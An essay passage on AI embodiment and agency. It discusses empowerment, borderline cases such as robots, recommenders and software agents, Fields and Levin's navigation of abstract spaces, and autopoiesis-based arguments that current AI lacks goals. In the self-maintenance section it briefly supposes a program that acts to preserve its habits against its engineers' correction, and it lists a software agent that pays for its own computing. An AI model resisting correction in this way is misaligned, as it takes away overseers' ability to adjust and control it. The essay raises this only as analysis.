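Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a way to measure how much control a system has. They call it empowerment, and define it as the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its later sensor readings:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the action and S′ is the sensor reading that follows. Their mutual information, I(A; S′), is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the reading. This number depends on how often the agent takes each action, so the formula uses the probabilities p(a) that make it largest.

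A robot might be able to move north, south, east or west, with each move reliably producing a different sensor reading. If it chooses all four equally often, an observer who doesn't know the choice faces four equally likely readings, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the choice removes all of it, so the robot's empowerment is 2 bits. If the robot is stuck in a hole and all four moves produce the same reading, there is no uncertainty to remove, so its empowerment is 0. If north and south produce one reading, and east and west another, its empowerment is 1 bit.

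Empowerment improves on structural coupling, since a granite outcrop has no alternative actions and so scores 0. But it doesn't identify bodies either. A recommender might show a user either a cooking video, which she clicks on 90 per cent of the time, or a football video, which she clicks on 10 per cent of the time. If it shows each equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether she will click. Knowing which video it showed reduces this to about 0.47 bits, so the recommender's empowerment is about 0.53 bits, all of it from its influence on her.

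The score also depends heavily on which inputs count as sensor readings. YouTube's program read a history that included the videos it had recommended. If that history counts, a recommender that chooses among a million videos has an empowerment of about 20 bits even if no user responds, because its next input includes the video it chose.

The user isn't part of the recommender's body, because she decides whether to click. A better candidate is the row of thumbnails on her screen, which the program changes reliably and uses to influence her. But the program doesn't sense the row, so if a fault left the screen blank, it would still receive a record of having recommended the videos. A robot arm that hits a box, in contrast, gets joint readings that differ from the ones its motors should have produced. Engineers could let the recommender check what appeared on the screen, and the thumbnails would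 then be something like a very simple virtual body.

### Five borderline cases

An industrial robot clearly has a manipulable body. Its program reads the angle of each joint, drives the motors and uses the gripper to move parts along the line. Miller counts sensations of one's own movement as sensing, so even a robot without cameras meets the sensing requirement. It has positive empowerment as long as its motors work. Some controllers model the effects of their outputs by calculating how the arm will respond to a command, while others only correct errors as they arise. An industrial robot can therefore meet every definition of having a body even if it only repeats one weld.

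It is hard to say whose body a remotely operated robot is. The robot has cameras and motors, but a human operator receives the images and chooses the movements. On Miller's account of people, an operator who uses a joystick treats the robot as a tool, because their hands have to move first. Miller also discusses the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's case of a man who controls a machine through signals from his brain. Because no intermediate movement is needed, Miller accepts the machine as part of what makes the man embodied. This distinction may seem arbitrary, especially as skilled operators might stop noticing their hands. Either way, the person is the agent, and the robot's own software only relays signals.

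A simulated animal has a virtual body, which a program controls through simulated senses and movements. It would not count as embodied under Miller's definition, which requires the objects it moves to be physical. The definitions based on prediction and empowerment don't require this. If four simulated moves produce four distinct simulated readings, empowerment is still 2 bits. A virtual body may be hard for the controlling program to distinguish from a physical one, since the program receives and sends numbers in both cases. But the program can affect very different things through each body, because a simulated paw can't knock a real cup off a table. Researchers can also return a simulated animal to its starting point, undamaged, after every trial.

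A language model that drives a robot may not control its body directly. Huang and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which a large model breaks an instruction into steps and separate controllers carry them out. The model may send "pick up the cup" without handling any joint angles. The complete system has a manipulable body, but it is doubtful whether the language model does. Other designs connect the model to the body more closely. RT-2, for example, takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs a sequence of actions for the robot's base and arm. The same kind of model can also run without a robot, so whether it has a body depends on how people deploy it.

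Sandini, Sciutti and Morasso (2025) argue in *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society* that most "embodied AI" treats the body as a set of peripherals, with information passing one way from the sensors through the model to the motors. In living things, they say, acting and sensing shape each other, and thought develops from that experience. The one-way description seems too strict for a robot in operation, because each movement changes the next camera image. It fits training better, since most of these models learn from recorded data they did not help produce.

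A software agent that uses a computer through its screen receives screenshots and sends mouse movements and keystrokes. The cursor comes close to being a body, because the agent sees where it is, moves it, and uses it to open files and press buttons. The cursor also stays the same from one task to the next, which Miller thinks is an important benefit of having a body. In one study that Miller cites, a program had learned the video game *Breakout*, in which a paddle bounces a ball at targets. When researchers moved the paddle up the screen, the program struggled, while human players adapted quickly. Miller suggests that the people were still using the same hands and eyes, but for the program the change was like having its hand moved a metre away. The players had also seen other games and moving objects, so the comparison can't show how much of their advantage came from their bodies.

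But a software agent doesn't need a cursor the way a robot needs its arm. Many software agents, like Etzioni's softbot, type commands instead and can copy, edit or delete the same files. If having a manipulable body made a software agent an agent, it would stop being one whenever it switched from the mouse to the command line, even if its goal and results stayed the same.

### An experiment with one body and several controllers

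Giving a program a body can make a task harder. *Discerning Quantity* (Donnelly and Keedwell, 2026) tested whether learning programs that control a simulated body could tell a larger number of rewards from a smaller one in Animal-AI, a virtual arena inspired by animal psychology experiments. The body started each trial on a barrier between two pits, one holding a single reward and the other holding two, and could enter only one pit. It sensed objects and their distance with nine rays spread over 60 degrees.

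One program, A-Learning, imitates how animals learn by association. The other, PPO, is a widely used reinforcement learning method. Each ran ten times at every setting, with 1,000 trials per run. Earlier research had predicted that A-Learning would reliably come to prefer the larger reward, but that prediction came from a text-based simulator in which the program simply chose between "more food" and "less food".

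The prediction failed in the simulated body. A-Learning learned to collect both rewards in eight of ten runs at the best of six settings. At the other five it was unreliable and often kept returning to whichever reward it had found first. PPO carried over movement patterns from its training. Versions trained in a straight tunnel tended to walk along the top of the barrier until they hit the edge of the arena, and those trained in an open field tended to move in spirals.

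The body was good enough for the task. Donnelly and Keedwell also gave it to a simple hand-written program that turned towards the side with more rewards, and this program collected both rewards in every trial. In a second experiment, with two rewards against three, they increased the number of rays to 15 so that the body could detect all five rewards at once, but A-Learning's results did not significantly change.

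The study doesn't isolate the effect of having a body, because moving from text to a three-dimensional arena also changed what the programs perceived and how many steps they needed to reach a reward. Training also affected the results. With the same body, PPO scored an average of 0.52 when the rewards in its training tunnel were up to 30 units away, and 0.26 when they were up to 10 units away. It trained for only 10,000 time steps, about as many as in 33 full-length test trials, so longer or more varied training might have produced much better results. The study is better evidence that success in an abstract version of a task doesn't guarantee success once a program has to see and move.

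### Whether a body is sufficient for agency

In their survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) write that an embodied AI system "necessarily has agency". By agency they mean that it performs intentional actions, which it desires to perform and completely controls. They describe embodied systems as having a tangible physical form through which to perceive and interact with their environment. They cite other work for the claim about agency but do not argue for it themselves.

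If "agent" has its textbook meaning, the claim is nearly true by definition, because a system that senses and moves a body already has sensors and effectors. The claim is much less plausible for agency in their own sense. A welding robot has a tangible form, senses its joints and changes the things around it, but there is no reason to think it wants to weld. Sandini and colleagues describe the industrial machines of the last century as having no autonomy or intelligence. A remotely operated robot is an even clearer counterexample, because someone else chooses everything it does.

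Donnelly and Keedwell's experiment provides another counterexample, with a virtual body. Every ten time steps, their baseline program chose at random between moving in one of eight directions and standing still. It could move in the same ways as the learning programs and the hand-written one. If the body were enough for goal-directed agency, the random program would have had such agency too. The differences between these programs came from how they selected their movements. The 2026 review of health-care AI found similar differences among robots in use.

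One could defend the claim by defining "embodied" more strictly, as Miller sometimes does by requiring an embodied thing to interact with the world intentionally. Such a body would guarantee a good deal of agency, but only because the definition already includes it. Elsewhere, Miller treats embodiment and agency as separate, saying that richer senses and better ways of acting give a model embodiment, but that it still needs goals and expectations about what its actions will achieve. Miller denies that language models have such goals, arguing that they only predict plausible text. That argument is weaker for a software agent that pursues a task over many steps and changes its approach when something fails, but the agent could do this with or without a robot.

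Mumuni and Mumuni's own survey supports the same conclusion. They list "goal-awareness" as something engineers must provide for in an embodied system, and report that language models have only a limited amount of it without further work. The methods they describe for adding it include writing goals into the prompt, training on examples chosen with a goal in mind, and adding a separate planning program. These methods all change the controller and leave the body unchanged.

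## Navigation: physical space and the abstract spaces of Fields and Levin

Animals and mobile robots use their bodies to get somewhere, and some accounts treat this ability as part of embodiment. Crook rates the recommender so low partly because it lacks it.

In the ordinary version of this criterion, an agent finds its way through a structured physical environment. Places are definite distances apart, and walls, slopes or currents make some routes easier than others. The agent's location limits what it can sense and where it can go next, and if something blocks its way, it has to find another route.

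A bacterium meets this criterion. It swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that turn it in a random direction, and gradually moves towards food this way. A robot arm on an assembly line is a less clear case. Its gripper moves through space, but an arm that replays a fixed path would follow that path into an obstacle. A warehouse robot that drives around a fallen box clearly navigates. The recommender and the software agent don't move through physical space, although people talk about "going to" a folder or a website. Whether this is only a figure of speech depends on what counts as a space.

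### Spaces of genes, chemistry and shape

Fields and Levin (2022), in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, define a space as a collection of states with some measure of how similar or distant they are. The positions on a map form a space, and so do all the patterns of gene activity a cell could have, since one can count how many genes differ between two patterns. Fields and Levin call the latter transcriptional space. Physiological space contains a body's possible chemical and electrical states, and "morphospace" contains its possible shapes. A system's action space covers every way it can change itself or its surroundings, and its intelligence is its competence at navigating that space. They take the underlying idea from William James, who described intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means.

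Fields and Levin argue that physical movement came late. Cells used electrical signals to coordinate growth long before animals had nerves and muscles, and Fields and Levin propose that evolution reused the same error-correcting loops for movement by attaching them to different sensors and effectors. The slime mould *Physarum* moves by growing, so its route through a maze is also a change of shape. It spreads along every passage and then withdraws from all but the shortest path between two sources of food.

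Fields and Levin call embodiment critical for artificial intelligence but add that it "does not have to be in the classic 3D space", which is why Crook cites them as opponents of his spatial requirement. However, they don't discuss recommenders, and they define a space so broadly that almost any program moves among the states of one. Navigation can therefore distinguish some programs from others only by how competently they navigate.

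### Flatworms in barium

Fields and Levin's main example of navigation in transcriptional space comes from an experiment on planarian flatworms, which can regrow lost body parts. Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, kept the worms in a solution of barium chloride. Barium blocks potassium channels, the pores through which potassium ions cross a cell's membrane. Nerve cells need these channels to keep their electrical balance, and the worms' heads soon disintegrated. While still in the solution, the worms grew new heads that barium did not harm. Relatively few genes differed in activity between the old heads and the new ones.

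Fields and Levin find this remarkable because flatworms do not encounter barium in the wild, so they would not have evolved a specific response to it. The cells also could not have tried every pattern of gene activity, because even if each of 40,000 genes could only be on or off, the number of possible patterns would have about 12,000 digits. Bacteria can adapt through random changes because the rare survivors multiply, but flatworm cells do not replace themselves fast enough for that.

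Nobody knows how the worms do it. Fields and Levin suggest that the cells may generalise, responding to barium as they would to other things that upset a cell's voltage, for which the worms may have inherited a solution. If this is right, it weakens the example, because the cells would be selecting from a small stock of inherited responses rather than searching a space with thousands of dimensions. A fuse doesn't navigate, although it also copes with electrical faults that its designer never imagined, because it responds to any excessive current.

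The 2019 study analysed worms in pooled samples, so it couldn't show whether different worms reached different solutions, and it didn't separate the effects of barium from those of growing a new head. In the preprint *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026) tried to fix both problems. They put 50 worms in separate dishes of barium chloride and 35 in separate dishes of spring water. Some of the worms in barium died, but most lost their heads and grew new ones. After 23 days, they measured gene activity in 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium, six untreated worms that had stayed whole, and six untreated worms that had regrown from tail pieces.

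The barium worms differed from whole untreated worms in the activity of 132 of 39,721 genes, while worms that had regrown from tails differed in 1,853. Only 42 genes were in both sets, so most of the response to barium was not ordinary regrowth. Several of the genes that became more active help control the flow of ions. Ten of the 12 barium worms had similar patterns of gene activity and the other two had a different one, which Kapsetaki and colleagues treat as only suggestive of a second solution. In a separate comparison, whether worms lived alone or in a group of 30 made almost no difference.

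So the worms that recover end up in much the same small region of a vast space. Researchers still don't know how they get there, because measuring gene activity destroys the worm, so each animal provides only one snapshot. The researchers also sampled only fully regrown worms, and the worms were clones, so they could be expected to respond alike whether or not their cells were searching for anything.

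### Tadpoles with scrambled faces

The case for navigation in morphospace is stronger. When a tadpole turns into a frog, its eyes, jaws and other facial organs have to change position. Fields and Levin report that researchers made tadpoles with scrambled faces and that these became largely normal frogs. If each organ had moved a set distance in a set direction, the frogs' faces would have been scrambled too. The organs instead took paths that they never take in normal development, and some went too far and came back.

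This fits James's description well, because the starting point and the route vary while the destination stays the same. It is still unclear how the animals do this. *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* notes that earlier work on misplaced facial parts did not explain how the animals detect a defect or what prompts them to correct it.

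Morphospace is useful in this example even though each eye and jaw moves through ordinary physical space, because the correct position for an eye depends on where the rest of the face is. The tissue restores the arrangement of the whole face, which morphospace represents as a single point.

### Markov blankets

Fields and Levin also have a more general argument that physical space is not special, and it relies on the idea of a Markov blanket. This is a set of states that lies between the inside of a system and the outside, so that each affects the other only through the blanket. If i stands for the internal states, e for the external states and b for the blanket, then

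p(i, e | b) = p(i | b) · p(e | b)

Once you know the state of the blanket, learning more about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. A bacterium's blanket includes the surface receptors that respond to nearby chemicals and the flagella that propel it. A sugar molecule a millimetre away doesn't affect the bacterium's internal chemistry until it reaches a receptor. Fields and Levin compare the blanket to an application programming interface, the set of requests and replies through which two programs exchange data without access to each other's workings.

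They then calculate how large a space the blanket defines. If the blanket has n variables that can each take m values, they give each combination of a variable and a value its own dimension, which makes N = n × m dimensions. Ten variables with five values each would give 50. For real organisms, N is so large that none could model the whole space, so they model groups of variables that tend to change together. On this account, physical space is one of several useful simplifications. As an animal walks, the apparent positions of the objects around it all shift in a regular way, and a model of this regularity is a model of three-dimensional space. Chemical concentrations also vary together, and a model of that pattern gives a bacterium a space of chemical gradients.

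Having a Markov blanket does not make something an agent. Fields and Levin say that any system stable enough to be identified over time has one, and they mention work that models the global climate this way. They hold that all such systems act to reduce their variational free energy, which here is roughly their uncertainty about what will happen at the blanket. A recommender would have a blanket too, with viewing histories coming in and recommendations going out. Fields and Levin add that part of every blanket takes in energy and gets rid of heat, and that the system cannot get information about this part. A data centre's power supply and cooling fans fit this description well, since the recommender has no input about either.

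### Why the choice of space depends on an observer

A biologist studies a cell from outside its Markov blanket. She can record its inputs and outputs, but more than one internal organisation could produce the same record. Fields and Levin conclude that such experiments cannot establish which spaces the cell itself uses. She can only build a model in terms of her own instruments and concepts. A colleague might model the same cell as moving through a different space, and both models could be useful. Fields and Levin treat statements about a system's goals as engineering claims, which people should judge by how much they help predict and control the system.

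They also count the system itself as an observer. A simple organism could build something like a space by detecting which of its actions cancel a change in what it senses. If one movement makes a patch of light brighter and another reverses the effect, the two can serve as opposite directions. Human infants do something similar when they babble and wave their arms, trying actions at random and learning their effects.

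A space may therefore exist only in a scientist's description, or the system may also use it to organise its own activity. It is hard to tell which is true of the flatworm. For a recommender, engineers can check by reading the program.

### A recommender that uses two numbers

The recommender in this example, like YouTube's 2018 program, matches users to videos by comparing vectors, or lists of numbers, but its vectors have only two numbers each. The first number stands for cooking and the second for football, and the user's vector is (0.6, 0.8). The program scores a video by multiplying each number in the user's vector by the corresponding number in the video's vector and adding the results, which gives the dot product.

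| Video | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A cooking lesson | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 |
| A football match | (0, 1) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| What footballers eat | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.98 |

The program shows the third video, and then moves the user's vector a tenth of the way towards it:

(0.6, 0.8) + 0.1 × [(0.7, 0.7) − (0.6, 0.8)] = (0.61, 0.79)

The vector that moved through the space represents the user, not the recommender, which has no position there. The recommender is like someone who moves a pin across a map to follow a friend's journey without travelling themselves. The vector may not even describe the user correctly, because this simple program updates it as soon as it shows the video. It would move in the same way if she had put down her phone and left the room.

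Fields and Levin could reply that the system does not have to move. Their action spaces include changes to the surroundings. They describe an implanted insulin pump as a simple robot that navigates physiological space, although it is the patient's blood chemistry that changes. By the same reasoning, a recommender could navigate the space of its user's interests or habits by steering her through it.

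The two-number program doesn't do this either. It only picks the highest score and adjusts its record, whereas an insulin pump has a target and responds to error. The third video also scores 0.98 against the new vector, so the program will keep showing it while the vector slowly moves towards (0.7, 0.7), and nothing the user does can correct this.

Real recommenders have a better claim to navigation. YouTube's program learned from what users clicked and watched, so it had feedback, and longer viewing was something like a target. If engineers removed the videos it had been relying on, it could recommend others that also kept users watching, which is a modest case of reaching the same end by different means. It steers the user's viewing and uses the vector to keep track of her.

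In one respect, the case for the recommender is stronger than the case for the flatworm. The program calculates how well the vectors match, so the space is part of how it works as well as how engineers describe it. No one has yet shown that a flatworm's cells contain a comparable map of gene activity.

A 2026 extension of Fields and Levin's idea to modern AI proposes that all cognition consists of mapping things into a space and then navigating that space by reducing errors step by step. Transformers, the networks behind language models, would qualify because they turn words into vectors (called embeddings) and repeatedly adjust each vector based on the words around it. Diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise in stages, would also qualify. A recommender that matches vectors fits this definition easily too.

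The parallel may well help researchers understand how such systems process information, but it is weaker evidence that they are agents. A transformer can adjust its vectors from the first layer to the last without any response from the outside world. The tadpole's jaw, by contrast, can overshoot because it moves within a physical face, where it can end up in the wrong place.

### Whether every optimiser navigates

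If a recommender navigates, then anything that settles into a preferred state seems to navigate too. For example, water runs downhill until it can go no lower, and a program that fits a straight line to data moves through a space of possible slopes until the errors stop shrinking.

Fields and Levin largely accept this. They place magnets, biochemical networks, bacteria, moths and people on a single continuum, because they think there was no point in biology at which "mere" mechanism suddenly became goal-directed. Systems that only roll downhill are at the bottom. This answer is not much use, though, without a way to tell where a system belongs on the continuum. They suggest using a system's ability to cross a space without getting caught in a local optimum, a state better than all its neighbours but worse than one further away. Water fails this test when it collects in a hollow halfway down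 a hill.

A recommender faces the same problem. Suppose a user watches cooking videos for 20 minutes a day. She would watch astronomy for 40, but the program can discover this only by trying history videos, which she would watch for only five. A program that always makes the best next choice will stay with cooking forever. YouTube's program chose videos by probability, so it sometimes showed one with a low score. Such a program could reach astronomy, but only by chance. Living tissue can also end up in the wrong place in the space of possible body shapes. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, researchers cut off flatworms' heads and briefly blocked the electrical connections between cells. Some of the worms grew heads shaped like those of other species, although their genes had not changed.

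Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025), propose a way to put a number on competence. They first define a problem space as

P = ⟨S, O, C, E, H⟩

For a recommender, S would be the possible states of the user, O the recommendations that can change them, and C the moves that are impossible, such as showing a deleted video. E would be the measure of success, here watch time, and H how far ahead the system looks. They then compare the expected cost of reaching a goal by blind search, τ_blind, with the cost to the system in question, τ_agent:

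K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

If random choices took an average of 5,000 recommendations to find a video the user watches to the end, and the recommender took 10, then K would be log₁₀ 500, or about 2.7. A system that does no better than chance scores 0, and each additional point means it searches ten times more efficiently. When a search has independent stages whose efficiency ratios multiply, their K values add.

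Chis-Ciure and Levin apply the measure to amoebas that move towards a chemical signal and to the flatworms in barium. They estimate that these organisms search between 200 and 10²¹ times more efficiently than chance, or K values of about 2.3 to 21. They consider their assumptions conservative.

The numbers depend heavily on what counts as blind search. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge this and require the random searcher to have the same permitted moves and costs as the organism. But no one knows which moves are open to a flatworm's cells. If they choose among 1,000 inherited responses, a blind search would take about 1,000 tries, and K could be at most 3. A value near 21 assumes that the cells face a far larger space, and the barium experiments don't show whether they do.

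A high K also doesn't guarantee agency. A program can find a name in an alphabetical list of a million by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the name, and repeating. This takes about 20 steps, while looking at random takes a million on average, so K is about 4.7. That is higher than the lower of the two biological estimates, yet few people would call the procedure an agent. Chis-Ciure and Levin offer K as a measure of intelligence and accept that it is not automatically a measure of cognition in the full sense.

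Fields and Levin's definition of intelligence suggests a better test, because it requires a system to reach its goal despite unforeseen obstacles. Binary search fails if someone shuffles the list, whereas a tadpole's facial organs still reach their places after experimenters have rearranged them. To test a recommender, engineers could withdraw a user's favourite kind of video without warning and compare how quickly her viewing recovers with the recommender and with random recommendations. The result would be better evidence of the recommender's competence than its score in normal conditions.

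### Whether the observer does all the work

An observer can always describe something as moving through a space of its possible states and call the state where it ends up its goal. For example, one could plot the temperature and moisture of a granite outcrop and say that the rock navigates towards equilibrium with the air.

The reply is that such descriptions have to be useful. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, ranks systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. One has to alter a mechanical clock's parts, but can simply reset a thermostat's target without knowing how it will reach it. One can train an animal with rewards and persuade a person with an argument. Levin thinks it is a mistake to credit a thermostat with hopes and dreams, because doing so doesn't help anyone predict or control it. Describing the granite as a navigator is useless for the same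 reason. A recommender in training ranks fairly high on this scale, since engineers change its behaviour by changing what they reward and let the learning process find the means.

This reply works only if agency depends on how best to deal with a system. Barandiaran and colleagues reject that idea because they don't think an observer can set an agent's boundary. A bacterium builds its own membrane, whether or not anyone finds it useful to say so, while engineers decide what counts as the recommender's inputs and outputs. Fields and Levin can answer that the system is an observer too. That answer supports the case for the bacterium's agency more strongly than the case for the recommender's, because the recommender's space contains users and videos but not the recommender itself.

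Roli and colleagues object that Markov blankets are limited to pre-existing categories. The formula N = n × m illustrates the problem because it starts with a fixed list of variables and values, and everything the system can sense or do is some combination of them. If an organism acquires a new sense, the list changes, and the formula doesn't describe how.

Fields and Levin expect the list to grow. They argue that pressure to predict better drives the evolution of new senses, and that people extend their Markov blankets with instruments. Chis-Ciure and Levin include constraints, measures of success and planning horizons in their definition of a problem space partly because organisms often change these themselves. They regard this ability as a mark of biological intelligence.

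These replies are about living things and add little to the case for the recommender. It can receive new videos every day, but engineers decided in advance that it can only recommend them. A software agent that writes its own tools is harder to classify because it adds to the operations available to it, though every tool is still built from what its computer can already do.

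## Self-maintenance: keeping up the conditions for continued existence

A bacterium makes the parts it moves with, and it falls apart if it stops making them. Some theoretical biologists and philosophers think agency begins with this self-maintenance. If they are right, a recommender system would not become an agent by gaining an arm or wheels, because it still wouldn't have to do anything to keep existing.

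### How a cell keeps itself going

Roli and colleagues build their account of agency on autopoiesis, a term that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the early 1970s for a system's production of its own parts. A bacterium, for example, turns some of its nutrients into proteins and membrane. In the podcast interview *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (Brain Inspired, 2026), Jaeger contrasts a tree, which turns carbon from the air into wood, with a car, which burns its fuel and expels the exhaust.

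To explain how a collection of chemicals can produce itself, Roli and colleagues use the idea of a constraint, which they take from work that Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio published in 2015. Suppose some process turns A into B. Then C is a constraint on that process over a period of time τ if

1. the process A → B runs differently with C than without it, and
2. the process leaves C unchanged over that period, so that C(t + τ) = C(t).

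An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, is a constraint because each reaction leaves it unchanged. Blood vessels are constraints too, since they direct the flow of blood and barely change while it passes. Over hours or days, however, an enzyme wears out and the cell has to make another, so the same molecule is a constraint on a fast process and the product of a slower one.

A set of constraints is closed if each one helps to produce at least one other and depends on at least one other for its own production. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) follows the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr in describing a living cell as a closed network with three parts.

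| Part | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | Drive the reactions that make proteins, fats and other large molecules | The cell's interior, where new proteins fold into working enzymes |
| Interior | Provides the chemical conditions in which proteins fold and membranes assemble | The membrane, which controls what enters and leaves |
| Membrane | Lets nutrients in and waste out through transporter proteins | The enzymes, which make its materials, and the interior, where it assembles |

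If the transporters fail, the cell's internal chemistry drifts, new enzymes no longer fold properly, and the cell soon cannot make new transporters. Only the cell's organisation is closed. The cell must constantly exchange matter and energy with its surroundings, and it dies if the exchange stops. Its parts can change, as long as each closed state of the network develops from an earlier one. Roli and colleagues call such a system a "Kantian whole", after Immanuel Kant's idea that the parts of an organism exist for the whole and by means of it.

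Maintaining the network takes work, and energy can do work only when constraints direct it. Petrol that burns in the open only heats the air, but in an engine the cylinder walls confine the hot gas so that it pushes a piston. The engine's cylinders are made in a factory, whereas a cell uses some of its work to build the enzymes and membranes that let it do more. Stuart Kauffman calls this a work-constraint cycle, and Roli and colleagues hold that an autonomous system must complete at least one.

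A system of this kind can make and repair itself, but it can respond to its surroundings only if its closed network also includes the processes that regulate its boundary. Roli and colleagues call this interactive autonomy. When water seeps through a cell's membrane by osmosis, for example, the cell may benefit, but Barandiaran and colleagues do not count this as something the cell does, because its organisation does not drive the flow. Pumping ions out through the membrane and swimming towards sugar are better candidates for things the cell does. Roli and colleagues argue that a system that can do such things can tell what is good or bad for it, and that an organism becomes an agent when it can do this.

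*Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) traces the concept of closure through mathematical logic, cybernetics and theoretical biology, and lists at least eight versions. One of the most influential came from the biologist Robert Rosen, who asked where an organism's catalysts come from. If a catalyst F turns A into B, something must make F, something else must make that, and so on without end. An organism avoids this regress because its catalysts make one another.

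Rubin and colleagues complain that people often confuse closure with feedback. A thermostat has feedback, since it measures the temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off. But nothing in that loop makes or repairs the thermostat.

### The argument from needs to goals

Roli and colleagues, and Jaeger in his later work, use this biology to argue that AI systems are not agents. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

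1. An agent has goals of its own.
2. A system has goals of its own only if something matters to it.
3. Things matter only to a system that must work to stay in existence.
4. Present AI systems do not have to do this work.
5. So present AI systems are not agents.

Roli and colleagues argue that having a goal requires wanting to reach it, and that wanting anything requires having needs. Jaeger said on the Brain Inspired podcast that if a thing does not have to contribute to its own existence, nothing is good or bad for it, and it simply exists and does what it is told. In his 2023 paper, he calls continued existence an organism's primary goal and points out that nobody gave the organism that goal.

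Barandiaran and colleagues make a similar link between norms and what they call precariousness. Unlike a planet, which cannot fail to follow the law of gravity, a bacterium can fail to find food, and that failure has consequences for it whether or not anyone is watching. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who observed that a living thing has to keep doing something to go on existing, while a lump of matter persists by inertia.

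Sugar "matters" to a bacterium in that it helps the bacterium stay alive and the bacterium responds to it accordingly. Words such as "want" and "matter" do not imply here that a bacterium feels anything.

### The three conditions and language models

Barandiaran and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their conditions of individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. Closure explains how a system could be an individual without an observer to draw its boundary. They think an agent must be an individual in this way because an observer is also an agent, so if every agent needed another to draw its boundary, the series of agents would never end. The other two conditions depend on individuality, since there has to be a system before anything can be the source of an action or succeed by its own standard.

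Barandiaran and Almendros apply the conditions to language models such as those behind ChatGPT. They conclude that a language model

- is not an individual in the required sense, because its own activity did not produce it and does not even directly affect it,
- does not generate its own norms or goals, and
- only partly meets the asymmetry condition, because it neither starts nor sustains its interactions.

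A prompt starts the model, and after training the model keeps no internal record of what it processes. The only record is the text so far, which the program feeds back into the model to generate more. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his aims.

Barandiaran and Almendros list five things that software agents add to a language model: longer memory, planning, checking of its own output, tools, and cooperation with other agents. These weaken their point about asymmetry, because an agent with a plan and a memory can carry on for many steps without a new prompt. They contribute less to individuality, because a memory file changes what the program does next, but the program still doesn't make the computer that stores the file.

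Rubin and colleagues reach the same conclusion about more recent systems. They accept that tool use, lasting memory and training from human feedback have given language models a kind of circular operation. But these loops circulate information, and they "do not regenerate the constraints that make those loops possible". People still supply the training procedure, the standards of evaluation, the machines and the electricity.

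All of this depends on accepting the three conditions. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that a rival theory, which explains minds as systems that draw inferences from representations of the world, makes it hard to deny that language models are agents.

Barandiaran and Almendros also allow for norms that do not come from metabolism. Many human goals have little to do with staying alive, and Barandiaran and Almendros trace these to habits, which support one another and last only as long as people keep acting on them. Smoking is a simple example, because each cigarette strengthens the habit while harming the body. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) follows the development of agency from self-maintaining protocells, which are simple cell-like systems, to human autonomy.

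If habits can ground norms, software might not need a metabolism to have them. YouTube's 2018 recommender had something like a habit, since it tended to keep promoting the videos that earlier recommenders had favoured. But this was a single tendency, whereas Barandiaran and Almendros have in mind a network of habits that makes up an identity. The recommender also did nothing to stop its engineers from correcting it. It would be harder to deny that a program had norms if its habits supported one another and it acted to preserve them.

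### Six test cases

The table below applies the three conditions to six cases. Barandiaran and colleagues discuss only the bacterium, so the other five verdicts extend their account.

| Case | Does it produce itself as an individual? | Does it regulate its interactions? | Do its norms come from its own organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A candle flame | No | No | No |
| A bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
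| A person on a ventilator | Yes | Yes, apart from breathing | Yes |
| A robot that changes its own battery | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| A recommender that earns its keep | No | Partly | No |
| A software agent that pays for its computing | No | Yes | Doubtful |

A candle flame maintains itself in a loose sense. Its heat melts the wax, the melted wax rises through the wick, and the vapour burns and gives off more heat. But the flame builds none of its own constraints. A candle maker supplied the wick and solid wax, and the flame uses them up. Jaeger groups flames with hurricanes and eddies, which release energy without putting any of it back into their own organisation. Self-maintenance is therefore broader than organisational closure, and a theory of agency that requires only self-maintenance will count the flame as an agent.

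A person on a ventilator relies on a machine to breathe. Barandiaran and colleagues consider the related case of a doctor operating on a patient. The operation serves a norm that the patient's body sets, but the doctor is the one acting. Similarly, a ventilated patient is not the agent of their own breathing. They are still an individual, because their cells use the oxygen to make and repair themselves. A ventilated patient who is awake can also act in other ways.

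Closure allows this kind of outside help because it requires each constraint to depend on at least one other in the network, but lets it depend on things outside the network too. No human is completely self-sufficient either; the body cannot make vitamin C, for instance. Roli and colleagues do not say how much outside help is too much, so some artificial cases are hard to judge.

**A robot that changes its own battery** is more of a challenge than the flame, because it responds to a threat to its own operation. Rubin and colleagues mention a branch of mathematics, viability theory, that describes such situations. If K is the set of states in which a system still works, its viability kernel is

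Viab(K) = {x ∈ K : at least one path from x stays in K indefinitely}

Suppose the robot uses one unit of charge per metre. It has 60 units left and is 40 metres from the rack of fresh batteries. It can go up to 10 metres further away, because it will then be 50 metres from the rack with 50 units left. If it goes any further, it will run out of charge before it gets back, even though it still has about 50 units when it makes the mistake. A robot that turns round in time regulates its behaviour by a standard it can fail to meet.

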